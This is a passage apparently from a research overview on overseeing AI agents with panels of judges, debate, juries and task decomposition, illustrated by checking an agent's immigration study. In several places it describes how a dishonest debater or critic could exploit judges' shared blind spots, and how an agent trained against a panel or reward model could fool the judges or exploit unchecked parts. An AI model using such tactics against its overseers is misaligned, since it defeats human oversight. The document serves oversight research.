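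### How many approvals to require

A majority rule treats both kinds of mistake alike, but the department may care much more about one than the other. Li and Hai build on work from the 1980s by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, who studied how an organisation's approval rules affect the mistakes it makes. Suppose a rule accepts a share A of sound work and a share B of flawed work. Its loss is

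(1 − A) + κB,

where κ measures how much more the flawed cases matter. To get κ, multiply the share of flawed work by the cost of accepting it, then divide by the share of sound work times the cost of rejecting it. If 80 studies in 100 are sound and wrongly accepting one costs 16 times as much as wrongly rejecting one, κ is (20 × 16)/(80 × 1) = 4.

Suppose five judges each approve 80% of sound studies and 25% of flawed ones. The table compares independent judges with judges that share a blind spot. The blind spot makes all five judges approve one flawed study in ten, and each judge independently approves a sixth of the other flawed studies, so each still approves 25% of flawed studies overall. Votes on sound studies are independent in both cases.

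| Approvals needed | Sound studies accepted | Flawed accepted, independent judges | Flawed accepted, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | Over 99.9% | 76.3% | 63.8% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.3% | 36.7% | 27.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 94.2% | 10.4% | 13.2% |
| 4 of 5 | 73.7% | 1.6% | 10.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 32.8% | 0.1% | 10.0% |

With independent judges and κ = 4, the best rule is to require four approvals out of five, which has a loss of 0.33, compared with 0.47 for a majority. With the blind spot, a majority is better, at 0.59 against 0.67, because requiring a fourth approval still rejects many sound studies but no longer keeps out many more flawed ones. Errors on flawed studies in this example have a correlation of one third, which is lower than Kohli's average.

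The blind spot can also make a unanimous vote weaker evidence that a study is sound than a four-to-one vote. If 80% of studies are sound, then 99.8% of those with exactly four approvals are sound, compared with 93% of those with five. This is because sound studies often lose a vote by chance, while the flawed studies that fool every judge get all five. Li and Hai prove that this reversal can happen when judges' errors are more correlated on bad work than on good work. No k-of-n rule can take advantage of it, because any rule that accepts four approvals must also accept five.

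To see whether choosing the threshold helps in practice, Li and Hai estimated each judge's approval rates and correlations on half of their items and tested the rules on the other half. They tried values of κ from 0.25 to 4.

| How the threshold was chosen | Average loss × 100 |
|---|---|
| Always a majority | 60.25 |
| By cost, assuming independent votes | 52.50 |
| By cost, using the measured correlations | 50.77 |

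Choosing the threshold by cost and correlation reduced the loss by about 16%, and more than four fifths of that reduction came from taking costs into account. The benefit was about 20% for panels of different models but only 2% for repeated votes by one model. The test items came from the same four sets as the items used for estimation, so a panel set up on one kind of work might need a different threshold on another. An agent trained against the panel could also change the judges' error rates.

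### Panels against the best judge and the average judge

According to Kohli, Verga and colleagues reported in 2024 that panels of smaller, diverse models did better than single large judges. They compared the panels with the average individual judge. In Kohli's main test, the panel also beat the average judge, 72.0% to 67.5%, but the best judge scored 71.8%, practically the same as the panel. On the other three tests, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points.

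Giving more weight to better judges barely helped. Even when the weights came from items with known answers, the most reliable methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, found much the same with small models. Their judges checked solutions to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions, and the best single judge was right 89.55% of the time. Of the ten three-member juries drawn from the top five judges, the best scored 89.61% and the worst 88.82%. The best jury's lead is smaller than the margin of error, and a jury of three costs about three times as much to run as a single judge. The judges also saw the correct answer to each question, which an overseer of a more capable agent wouldn't have.

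The members of a panel should be about equally good, or the weaker ones can outvote the strongest. Chen tested all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models, this time with votes on answers. The majority was on average ten percentage points less accurate than the group's best member on hard questions and two points less accurate on easier ones. When Chen matched the models for accuracy, a mixed group of three beat three samples from the best model by 2.7 points on average.

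A department with plenty of labelled cases would therefore often do as well with the judge that scores highest on them. Voting is more useful when the department can't tell which judge is best, or when the best judge changes from one type of study to another. Voting also offers some protection if the agent has learned to fool one of the judges. These experiments don't show how much, because nobody in them was trying to fool the judges.

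### Using the split to decide what to check

Besides a verdict, a panel produces a count of votes on each side. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, work out what this count reveals when the voters are independent and equally accurate. If the two verdicts were equally likely beforehand and one side wins by m votes, it is right with probability

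pᵐ / (pᵐ + (1 − p)ᵐ).

With 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall. After an 8–6 split, the chance that it is right is only 0.49/0.58 = 84.5%. A 5–3 split among eight advisers gives the same figure, because the chance depends only on the margin for advisers of a given accuracy.

Some disagreement is normal even in an excellent panel. If 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two advisers will disagree with the majority in about 61% of cases. An overseer who treated every split as a failure would waste a lot of time.

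Even when judges share errors, the margin of a vote helps indicate how likely the verdict is to be wrong. In Kohli's main test, 319 of the 1,000 verdicts were unanimous, and 9.1% of these were wrong. Independent judges would have been unanimously wrong only about 0.02% of the time. The split verdicts were wrong 36.9% of the time, so they accounted for roughly 250 of the panel's 280 mistakes. Someone with time to check only a few cases would have found more mistakes by starting with the split verdicts.

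This order can reverse when the judges rely on the same misleading evidence. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculate when this happens. In their model, nine workers vote on each case, and each worker is normally wrong 20% of the time. In one case out of ten, a shared failure such as a bad source makes each worker wrong 80% or 90% of the time. A verifier can check some cases and replace the majority's verdict with its own, which is wrong 2% of the time.

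| Which cases the verifier checks | Final error, workers 80% wrong in a shared failure | Final error, workers 90% wrong in a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.57% | 11.75% |
| Random cases | 9.06% | 9.41% |
| Close votes (5–4 and 6–3) | 7.93% | 9.98% |
| Those where a check helps most | 7.93% | 6.73% |

The verifier checks about a quarter of the cases under each of the last three policies. When a shared failure makes the workers wrong 80% of the time, close votes are the best to check. At 90%, checking close votes is worse than checking at random, and the best policy is to check unanimous votes first. Shared failures then produce unanimous wrong votes in 0.1 × 0.9⁹ = 3.9% of all cases, and ordinary cases produce unanimous right votes in 0.9 × 0.8⁹ = 12.1%, so about 24% of unanimous votes are wrong.

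The workers in these calculations are imaginary, and Kohli's data look more like the 80% case. But Kohli's judges didn't depend on a single source that could be wrong, whereas nine judges reading the same agent's report might. The department could check a sample of both close and unanimous votes to find out which case it is in. If it always trusted unanimous votes, it would miss the errors that all its judges share.

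Gorbett and colleagues propose a way to detect some of these errors without knowing the right answers. They ask each model separately about two claims, exactly one of which must be true. For the immigration study, one claim could be that the main estimate gets larger when the agent drops respondents with no recorded income, and the other that it doesn't. If two judges each accept both claims, they share a mistake. In the researchers' example, two judges both accept the false claim in 10 out of 100 pairs, and in six of those they both accept the true claim as well. The check detects those six shared errors but misses the other four, where both judges consistently believe the wrong claim. It would therefore miss most mistakes by judges that rarely contradict themselves.

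A verifier also has to be independent of whatever misled the voters. In Krishnamaneni and Kurni's model, if the verifier is always wrong during a shared failure, having it check every case gives an error rate of 11.8%, slightly worse than not checking at all in the 80% case. To check a unanimous approval of the immigration study, the official should open the survey's codebook instead of asking a tenth judge to read the agent's report.

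## Human judges, juries and panels that discuss before voting

A panel can replace the single judge of a debate, or the panel's members can argue with each other before they vote. The main reason to combine debate and voting in these ways is that a skilled debater can exploit a judge's consistent mistakes.

### A judge with a blind spot

An overseer can reduce random mistakes by asking a judge the same question several times, but a systematic mistake recurs each time. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) lists biased and context-sensitive judgement among five bottlenecks in human supervision.

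A dishonest critic can steer a debate towards leaf questions that the official gets wrong. If the official is always wrong about 10% of leaves and the critic can choose among 20, there is a 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88% chance that the official is wrong about at least one of them.

### Allowing for errors in unknown places

In a 2025 post for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Irving proposed a rule for debates in which people get some questions wrong and nobody knows which ones. The rule assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ.

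1. The proposer argues that a claim is true, and the critic tries to refute it.
2. The critic chooses a rule for marking questions. The rule may mark at most a share ε of the questions in μ.
3. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to a person, the critic can replace the person's answer with any other.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the proposer can win exactly when it has an argument that survives errors on any such share of questions. An honest critic can use its marks to cancel answers that people get wrong, but a dishonest one can cancel correct answers instead, so a true claim needs backup evidence.

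How much backup it needs depends on μ. If μ covers only the study's 180 leaf questions, all equally likely, and ε is 1%, the critic may mark one leaf. The original study loses because it needs every leaf to be true, but a version that showed the same effect in three separate surveys and needed only two of them would survive. If μ instead covers 100,000 questions the official might be asked at work, the critic may mark 1,000 of them, enough to include all 180 leaves, and no argument for the study can win.

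A commenter on the post raised a similar objection using questions about whether computer programs ever stop. The questions relevant to one program are a tiny share of all such questions, so the critic could rewrite every relevant answer. This assumes the critic sees the main question before choosing what to mark, as it does in the more detailed version of Irving's protocol.

Basing μ on the questions people ordinarily answer creates another problem, because trained debaters may ask very different ones. If the official is wrong about 1% of ordinary questions, the debaters could learn to ask mostly questions from that 1%. The overseer can watch trained debaters to see which questions they ask, but still has to assume that people answer most of those correctly.

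The marking rule may also be too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of the critic at the start and asking it whether it would reject a given question, resetting it each time. The overseer can test the copy on random questions from μ to check that it doesn't reject too many. But the copy would need to have worked out in advance which answers to distrust, which could be very hard. Irving also isn't sure how the result changes when debaters have limited computing power.

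Nobody has a good way to set ε either. A reply under the post suggests giving larger teams of experts more time on a sample of questions, to see how often the usual judges are wrong. Another suggestion in the discussion is to raise ε until the protocol stops being useful, then lower it slightly. This would give the overseer as much protection as possible while keeping the protocol useful, but that may not be enough.

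### Juries and shared biases

In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk on supervising more capable agents, Voudouris (2026) proposed having a jury of people judge each debate. The jury helps if its members have different blind spots, because the critic then needs a question that fools most of them at once.

Suppose nine jurors are each wrong about 10% of leaf questions, and their errors are independent. A majority is then wrong on only 0.09% of questions. A critic that can choose among 20 leaves has a 1.8% chance of finding one that fools the majority, compared with 88% for a single judge. But if 2% of questions fool all nine jurors, the critic's chance rises to about a third. Shared mistakes do more damage here than in an ordinary vote because the critic can look for them.

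Voudouris also warned that a jury can amplify a shared bias. If an argument is more likely than not to fool each juror, it is even more likely to fool a majority of them.

### Testing debate on people's prior beliefs

Carro, Mester and colleagues tested single judges, votes and discussions in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about. For example, one general pair was about whether people had built reliable supersonic aircraft. One of the specific pairs under it was about whether the American government in the 1970s banned supersonic passenger flights or paid for exploratory research and then gave up.

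Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two specific statements over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. The consultancy baseline used one copy, which the judge could question. The human judges were online participants who had agreed not to look anything up. About half already held the true general belief, so the experiment could measure both how often debate corrected judges and how often it misled them.

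| Protocol | Sample | Right before | Right after | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 0.118 |
| Debate, before a discussion with two models | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |
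| Debate, then a majority vote of three | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

The p-values are corrected for the number of tests. The paper reports 507 human decisions, but the five groups of people in the table add up to 493.

The main result for single judges depends on the 23 of 92 people who changed their answers after the debate. Of these, 19 switched to the right answer and four to the wrong one. This is good evidence that debate moved people in the right direction, but they were still only moderately accurate afterwards. They gave 53 right answers out of 92, and people guessing at random would do at least that well about 9% of the time.

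It is also weak evidence that debate beats consultancy. The final scores differ by nine points, too little to rule out chance with groups of this size. Debate's lead looks larger when measured by improvement, but the debate group started ten points lower and so had more room to improve.

The two discussion groups had first judged debates alone, as the main group did. Adding them to the main group gives 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This gain of about ten points is probably a better estimate of the effect than sixteen points.

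Accuracy rose most among people who started with the false general belief, from 20.0% to 44.4%, while the others went from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change was significant alone. After consultancy, people's average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, but they were no more accurate. After a debate, confidence was still informative, with accuracy at 61% overall and 74% among people who were at least 75% confident.

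Carro and colleagues based part of their design on a 2025 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, who used claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Debate also did better than a single adviser there, by 10% overall, but it helped people with mainstream beliefs (15.2%) more than sceptics (4.7%). The pattern may be different because people hold firmer views on contested subjects they have heard a lot about. If so, debate may be less able to correct the official if they already have a strong opinion about immigration.

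### What voting added

The increase from 45.8% to 65.3% compares group votes before and after a debate, so most of it is the effect of the debate, not of voting. The members of each group also never met. The researchers grouped people who had judged the same debate into threes and calculated how each group would have voted.

Voting seems to have raised accuracy by a few percentage points. The 324 people were right 58.6% of the time on average. Condorcet's formula predicts that a majority of three independent people with that accuracy will be right 62.8% of the time, and the actual majorities were right 62.5% of the time. Weighting votes by confidence, which lets one very confident person outvote two unsure ones, raised the number of groups with the right answer from 45 to 47. A difference of two groups is far too small to show that weighting helps.

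The people who met spent three to ten minutes in a chat room with one to three other participants and a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. People who instead talked with two models, each defending one of the statements, went from 54.3% to 57.1% accuracy, which wasn't a significant change. UK AISI's research agenda on human supervision, *Cognitive Science*, lists pooling people's ratings and letting people talk before they rate as possible ways to improve training signals, and these results favour pooling.

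### Model judges of the same debates

The researchers also collected more than 75,000 decisions from model judges. The table shows how these models performed without an assigned belief.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
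| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | 0.17 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Below 0.01 |

The larger models already knew most of the facts, so they could learn little from a debate. The human judges may have benefited more because they didn't already know most of the facts. This fits the earlier finding that debate helps most when the judge lacks information.

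The small models were biased toward the argument that came first, which a debater could easily exploit. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such bias in a similar test.

The researchers created well-informed and misinformed judges by writing a true or false general belief into the models' instructions. With Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, debate made the well-informed judges slightly more accurate (91.4% to 93.4%) and the misinformed ones less accurate (13.1% to 8.1%). Consultancy lowered the well-informed judges' accuracy from 92% to 75% and raised the misinformed judges' accuracy from 11% to 21%, perhaps because the judge deferred to whoever was speaking. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, debate raised overall accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1%.

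These judges may not resemble people who are honestly mistaken. Their instructions were to answer from an assigned point of view but to change their minds if the debate gave them strong reasons, so the results partly measure how each model handles that conflict. Rahman and colleagues used similar methods to give models a point of view, and their judges with assigned personas did better than both human judges and model judges without personas.

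The researchers wrote the statements, and no subject experts checked them. At least one of the supposedly true ones, that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, is debatable. The debaters also defended assigned statements, whereas a trained debater could look for the claim a particular judge is most likely to get wrong. These experiments may therefore underestimate the problem that juries are meant to solve.

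### Panels of models that talk

Carro and colleagues next formed panels of three or seven model judges, giving a narrow majority of each panel either the true or the false belief. Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, voting after a debate, were right 53.8% of the time overall, but 95.5% of the time when the majority was well informed and 12.1% when it was misinformed. Panels of seven were right 56.3% of the time, which is not significantly higher, since adding judges can't help much when the new ones hold the same belief as the others.

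When the copies discussed the question, they moved towards the majority. In panels of three, 25.1% of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority. Judges in the minority who were right changed their answer 25.8% of the time, while those who were wrong switched to the right answer 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%.

Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong answers may be more persuasive than right ones among similar judges, which would count against Irving and colleagues' premise that lies are harder to defend. But they found no significant difference in how often right and mistaken minorities gave way in the three-judge panels, and the false belief may have had a stronger hold on the judges who received it. The pattern also reversed in mixed panels, which combined five different models and gave each judge a made-up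 demographic background. In mixed panels of seven, right minorities gave way 11.1% of the time and mistaken ones 27.8%.

Discussion raised the accuracy of these mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006), while that of uniform panels fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The benefit could come from the different models, the invented backgrounds or both, since the researchers varied them together. They didn't test voting without discussion in mixed panels, so a plain vote might have done as well.

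### Discussion against a plain vote

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested whether multi-agent discussion adds anything to voting. Five copies of a model answered each question. The researchers either took the most common answer immediately or let the copies read each other's answers and revise their own for two, three or five rounds before voting. The seven question sets covered arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, everyday reasoning (two sets) and which of two responses people had preferred.

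| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Five copies, two rounds of discussion | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five copies, five rounds of discussion | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Five copies, vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |

In these results, every copy saw every answer. The overall pattern was the same when each copy saw only some of the answers, but performance was much worse when one central model combined them.

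Voting's lead depends heavily on the arithmetic questions, where the Qwen copies were right 99% of the time with a plain vote and 76% after two rounds of discussion. Without those questions, Qwen averages 73.2% with a vote and 73.4% with discussion, while Llama averages 69.7% with a vote and 67.2% with discussion. The results are better evidence that discussion rarely improves on a vote than that it usually does harm. Two rounds of discussion also take more computation than a vote, since every copy has to read and answer again.

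### Why discussion may leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a model in which agents learn only by counting answers.

1. Each agent has a weight for every possible answer. Suppose an agent has 6 units on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is p = 0.6.
2. The agent picks an answer at random in proportion to these weights, so it is right 60% of the time.
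3. Five such agents answer. Each sees all five answers, including its own, and adds one unit of weight for every answer it sees.
4. On average, 5 × 0.6 = 3 of the answers are right. The expected new belief is (6 + 3)/(10 + 5) = 0.6, the same as before.

More generally, let S be the agent's total weight, n the number of answers it sees, and p̄ the average belief in the right answer among the agents who gave them. The agent's expected new belief is

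(Sp + np̄) / (S + n),

which equals p whenever p̄ = p. The same calculation applies in the next round. A quantity whose expected next value is always its present value is called a martingale.

Individual discussions can still go well or badly, because the theorem only guarantees that gains and losses cancel out on average. Each agent's belief rises to 11/15 (73%) if all five agents happen to be right, and falls to 6/15 (40%) if all five are wrong.

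The theorem is about each agent's belief, but the final decision comes from a vote, which discussion can make less accurate. In the example, a majority of the five is right 68.3% of the time before any discussion and 67.5% after one round. The agents are as accurate as before, but they have all seen the same answers and now tend to be wrong at the same time.

Choi and colleagues found that the average accuracy of the five copies stayed nearly flat from round to round, as the model predicts. This doesn't confirm that the copies merely count answers, because accuracy could also stay flat if they read the arguments closely and persuaded each other of right and wrong answers equally often.

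### When discussion can help

The result depends on agents ignoring the reasons behind an answer. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a step in which each agent judges what it has read for itself. Suppose each agent in the example adds one unit of weight after reading the answers, and puts it on the right answer 80% of the time. Its expected belief in the right answer becomes (6 + 3 + 0.8)/16, or 61.3%. If it puts the unit there only 60% of the time, its expected belief stays at 60%. Discussion therefore helps only agents that are better at assessing arguments than at answering the question. The paper proposes training models to assess arguments.

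Confidence could have a similar effect. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that expected belief rises if agents give more weight to confident answers and confidence goes with being right. But Carro and colleagues found that their misinformed model judges were less confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Weighting votes by confidence still raised the accuracy of panels of seven with a misinformed majority from 20.7% to 42.9%, but it lowered the accuracy of panels with a well-informed majority from 91.9% to 81.3%. In the theory of *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, choosing more varied agents, by contrast, gives the group a better chance of starting with a right answer but leaves discussion itself neutral.

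The theorem also assumes that the agents each agent listens to believe in the right answer, on average, as strongly as it does. An agent that listened to better-informed agents would improve, although those agents might do worse by listening to it. Choi and colleagues extend their analysis to a group measure that remains a martingale when agents differ. They also gave copies of Qwen different professional roles. On 272 medical questions, the copies scored 84.2% after two rounds of discussion and 82.4% with a vote, a difference of five questions.

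*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the martingale result with a theorem by Hu and colleagues, who proved in 2025 that discussion can beat a majority vote under certain conditions. In their model, agents use each other's responses to work out the idea that a question depends on. The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about what agents learn from each other.

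Choi and colleagues also tried to keep copies from abandoning right answers. When they used the answer key to stop any copy from changing a right answer, accuracy on formal logic after five rounds rose from 50.0% to 68.3%. An overseer wouldn't have the key, and the researchers also tested two rules that don't need it. Copies either kept any answer that matched the majority or switched to the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both rules improved discussion, but the best average was about 76%, slightly below a plain vote.

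The martingale theorem doesn't apply to debate before a judge, because the debaters defend fixed positions instead of revising their beliefs, and the judge has to weigh reasons instead of counting answers. A judge who only counted answers would always see one debater on each side. If the judge started with the weights in the example, its belief in the right answer would fall from 60% to 7/12, or about 58%. Any improvement in the judge's accuracy has to come from what the debaters say, which the theorem leaves out. The theorem is more relevant to a jury whose members talk after a debate, and, consistent with it, the people in Carro and colleagues' chat rooms ended up about as accurate as they had started.

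### Voting or consensus

After discussion, a panel can vote or keep talking until everyone agrees. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg et al., 2025) compared the two. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, voting rules improved performance by 13.2% on reasoning tasks and consensus rules by 2.8% on knowledge tasks, each compared with other ways of deciding. More agents generally improved accuracy, but more rounds of discussion lowered it. Requiring agreement may help a little when one member remembers a fact that the others accept once they hear it. In reasoning tasks, members may reach the right answer by separate routes, and pressure to agree can make them abandon it.

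Panels required to reach consensus did worse in Carro and colleagues' own experiment. Accuracy in uniform panels of three fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion (p = 0.022), and nearly all of the loss came from panels where most judges had started with the true belief. In these discussions, 53.8% of judges in the minority changed their answer, about twice the rate when they were free to disagree.

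Much of this loss may have arisen because the researchers counted panels that failed to agree as wrong. About 16 of the 386 panels failed to agree. Overall, 24 panels went from a right majority to a wrong or missing answer, and five went the other way. If all 16 deadlocked panels began with a right majority, only eight of the 24 agreed on a wrong answer.

A deadlock would be more useful to the department than a false agreement, because it would prompt the official to open the files. The official should also record each judge's vote before discussion starts, since a unanimous final verdict doesn't show whether the judges agreed independently or gave in to the majority.

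## Decomposition: judging the parts of a task

A panel that votes on the immigration study still has to judge the whole study. Decomposition splits the task into smaller questions, and verifiers judge only the leaf questions, which are the ones not split any further.

### Every branch instead of one

Debate and decomposition both split a question into smaller ones, but a debate follows only the disputed branch. At the end of the debate, the official looks up one of the 180 facts behind the study, whereas decomposition checks all 180.

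Checking every leaf removes the need for a critic who knows where the mistake is. If one fact is false and nobody knows which, a competent verifier will still find it, provided the tree is small enough to check in full. A dishonest critic also can't steer the official towards a question the official gets wrong.

But the verifier has to be right far more often than in a debate, which requires a correct judgment of only one leaf. If the official has an independent 2% chance of misjudging each leaf, a sound study passes all 180 checks only about 3% of the time (0.98¹⁸⁰). The work also grows with the size of the tree, so in practice models have to answer most of the leaf questions.

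Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, point out another difference between debate and decomposition. In a debate, the model that answers a subquestion is also defending an answer to the main question. In their form of decomposition, an independent copy of the model answers each subquestion and is rewarded only for answering it well. For example, if a copy is asked how a survey records missing incomes, its reward does not depend on whether the study is judged sound.

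### Iterated amplification

Christiano and colleagues wanted to train models on tasks too large for a person to do or judge, such as comparing two designs for a city's transit system. In their method, iterated amplification, a person answers questions with the help of several copies of the model, and the model learns to give the same answers by itself.

1. The training program draws a question.
2. The person asks a useful subquestion, and a copy of the model answers it. This happens a fixed number of times.
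3. The person uses the subanswers to answer the original question.
4. A second model learns to imitate the person's choice of subquestions and way of combining subanswers. It then stands in for the person on most questions.
5. The main model learns to predict the final answers without any help.
6. The improved model supplies the copies for the next round.

The model starts out answering at random, so the person can answer only easy questions. Once the model has learned those answers, the person can hand easy subquestions to copies of the model and answer slightly harder questions. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* uses Amp(M) to mean a person with access to a model M. In this notation, M is always learning to imitate Amp(M). The paper also suggests having Amp(M) inspect M whenever M changes.

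One test problem used a rule that sends each of 64 numbers to another number. To find where a number is after 40 steps, you can ask where it is after 20 steps, then ask the same question about the result. Each level of splitting doubles the number of steps that can be covered, so five levels are enough for any question up to 63 steps.

Christiano and colleagues used five toy problems like this one, with a hand-written program in place of the person. The model learned them almost as quickly as a model trained on the true answers, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. It called the program 6,000 to 24,000 times per problem, whereas learning from true answers took tens of millions of examples. This suggests that a model can need far fewer examples of how to split a problem than of correct answers. But they acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can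 split real questions usefully.

They expect that people can, partly because the split doesn't have to be efficient. For the transit system, copies of the model could estimate costs, forecast use and look for risks, while a person decides how much each matters. If the copies and the person together do even slightly better than one copy alone, the model can learn from them.

The trained model doesn't keep the tree of subquestions, and may solve the problem in a completely different way. That makes it faster, but the department would receive an answer that isn't supported by checked answers to the lowest-level subquestions.

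### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) proposed a related method for tasks where people can't judge the result unaided. In this method, reward models learn to predict people's verdicts and then supply the reward in training.

1. People judge an agent's work on a simple task. A reward model learns from their verdicts, and the agent trains against it.
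2. That agent helps people judge work on a harder task, for example by summarising it or solving a part they have split off.
3. These assisted verdicts train a new reward model, which trains a second agent.
4. The second agent helps people judge a still harder task, and so on.

Suppose the task is to write a fantasy novel. People can't read a whole novel every time they judge one, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing the book. For a research paper, another agent would check whether the experiments were done correctly and whether the text reports the results accurately. The department could get similar help with the immigration study.

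Leike and colleagues describe their method as a form of iterated amplification. The main difference is that the agent learns to satisfy the assisted person instead of imitating them, so it can produce work that the person couldn't have produced. It can also exploit anything the person fails to check. The parts to be assessed therefore have to cover the whole task, and they suggest having one agent propose a list of things to assess while another looks for omissions. They leave open whether small mistakes by one agent lead to larger mistakes in the next.

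OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) applied the idea to whole novels. Models summarised short passages, then summarised the summaries, and people could use the lower-level summaries when judging the higher-level ones. The project split the task in one fixed way and began training on the summaries of short passages, so it tested only part of iterated amplification. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) still listed both iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling among techniques that nobody had evaluated on realistic tasks.

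### When the split loses the question

A verdict built from answers to smaller questions is reliable only if the task is split well. Together, those questions must settle the main question, and a model that chooses them can leave out the most important one.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested a method in which a model splits a question, answers the parts it is confident about and gives the rest to people. Across three datasets, the method gave the wrong answer to every question about whether an AI assistant was being deceptive. In one case, people got subquestions about the sources of a false claim and about alternative motives, but none about whether the assistant was being deceptive, so even perfect answers wouldn't have settled the original question. In some logic puzzles, the model translated each statement into formal logic but left out the step of solving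 the puzzle.

Even when a task is split well, whoever judges the smallest parts has to be honest and competent. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested an improved version of the same method on 3,957 questions relevant to AI safety. Three people judged each question, and the study used their most common answer.

| | People alone | People given subtasks |
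|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Questions the model got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Unsafe plans by agents | 89.7% | 84.9% |

Overall accuracy rose slightly, but people became worse at correcting the model, which is their job in oversight. On a set of questions about different cultures, the model had already filled in answers to 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its work, and the leaf verdicts counted as human often came from the model. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison of conditions does not establish that the method caused the differences.

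Some faults are visible only when the parts are considered together. Even if all twenty claims in the report were true, the study would be misleading if the agent had picked the most striking of a hundred analyses. The department could add a leaf question about how many analyses the agent ran, but only if someone thought of it. The same problem arises with an agent's actions. An agent might be allowed to read a confidential file and to publish a summary, but not to publish a summary of that file.

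Some tasks may not split well. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes dividing supervision among experts in different fields instead of dividing the task. Each expert rules out answers in their own field. For example, a heart specialist might say that a patient's illness isn't heart disease without knowing what it is. A model then learns from these partial judgments.

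### How errors add up

Suppose the department accepts a study only if all twenty claims pass, and a judge is right about each claim 95% of the time, independently. The chance that the judge is right about all twenty is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The department would therefore reject a sound study nearly two times in three.

Voting on each claim can help. If three independent judges are each right 95% of the time, their majority is right about a claim 0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 = 99.3% of the time, and right about all twenty claims 86% of the time. If the three judges always make the same mistakes, the extra votes add nothing. The table also includes an intermediate case, where half of each judge's errors come from a blind spot all three share.

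| Votes per claim | Right about one claim | Sound study accepted | Study with one false claim accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 95% | 36% | 1.9% |
| Three, independent | 99.3% | 86% | 0.6% |
| Three, half of errors shared | 97.3% | 58% | 1.6% |
| Three, all errors shared | 95% | 36% | 1.9% |

The last column assumes that judges are as good at spotting the false claim as they are at judging the others, so a flawed study rarely gets past every check. Suppose instead that every judge believes the false claim. With one vote per claim, the study passes only 38% of the time (0.95¹⁹), because judges often reject at least one true claim by mistake. With three independent votes on each of the other claims, it passes 87% of the time, because voting removes most of these random errors.

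Errors matter less if the conclusion still holds when a few leaves are wrong, as it does for the stable arguments in some debate protocols. Checking for contradictions also helps. In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, each level of splitting was slightly less accurate than the one below, since a correct answer depended on several correct subanswers. Their program returned a question mark when the subanswers were inconsistent, so the model didn't learn from an answer that was probably wrong.

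### A million steps without an error

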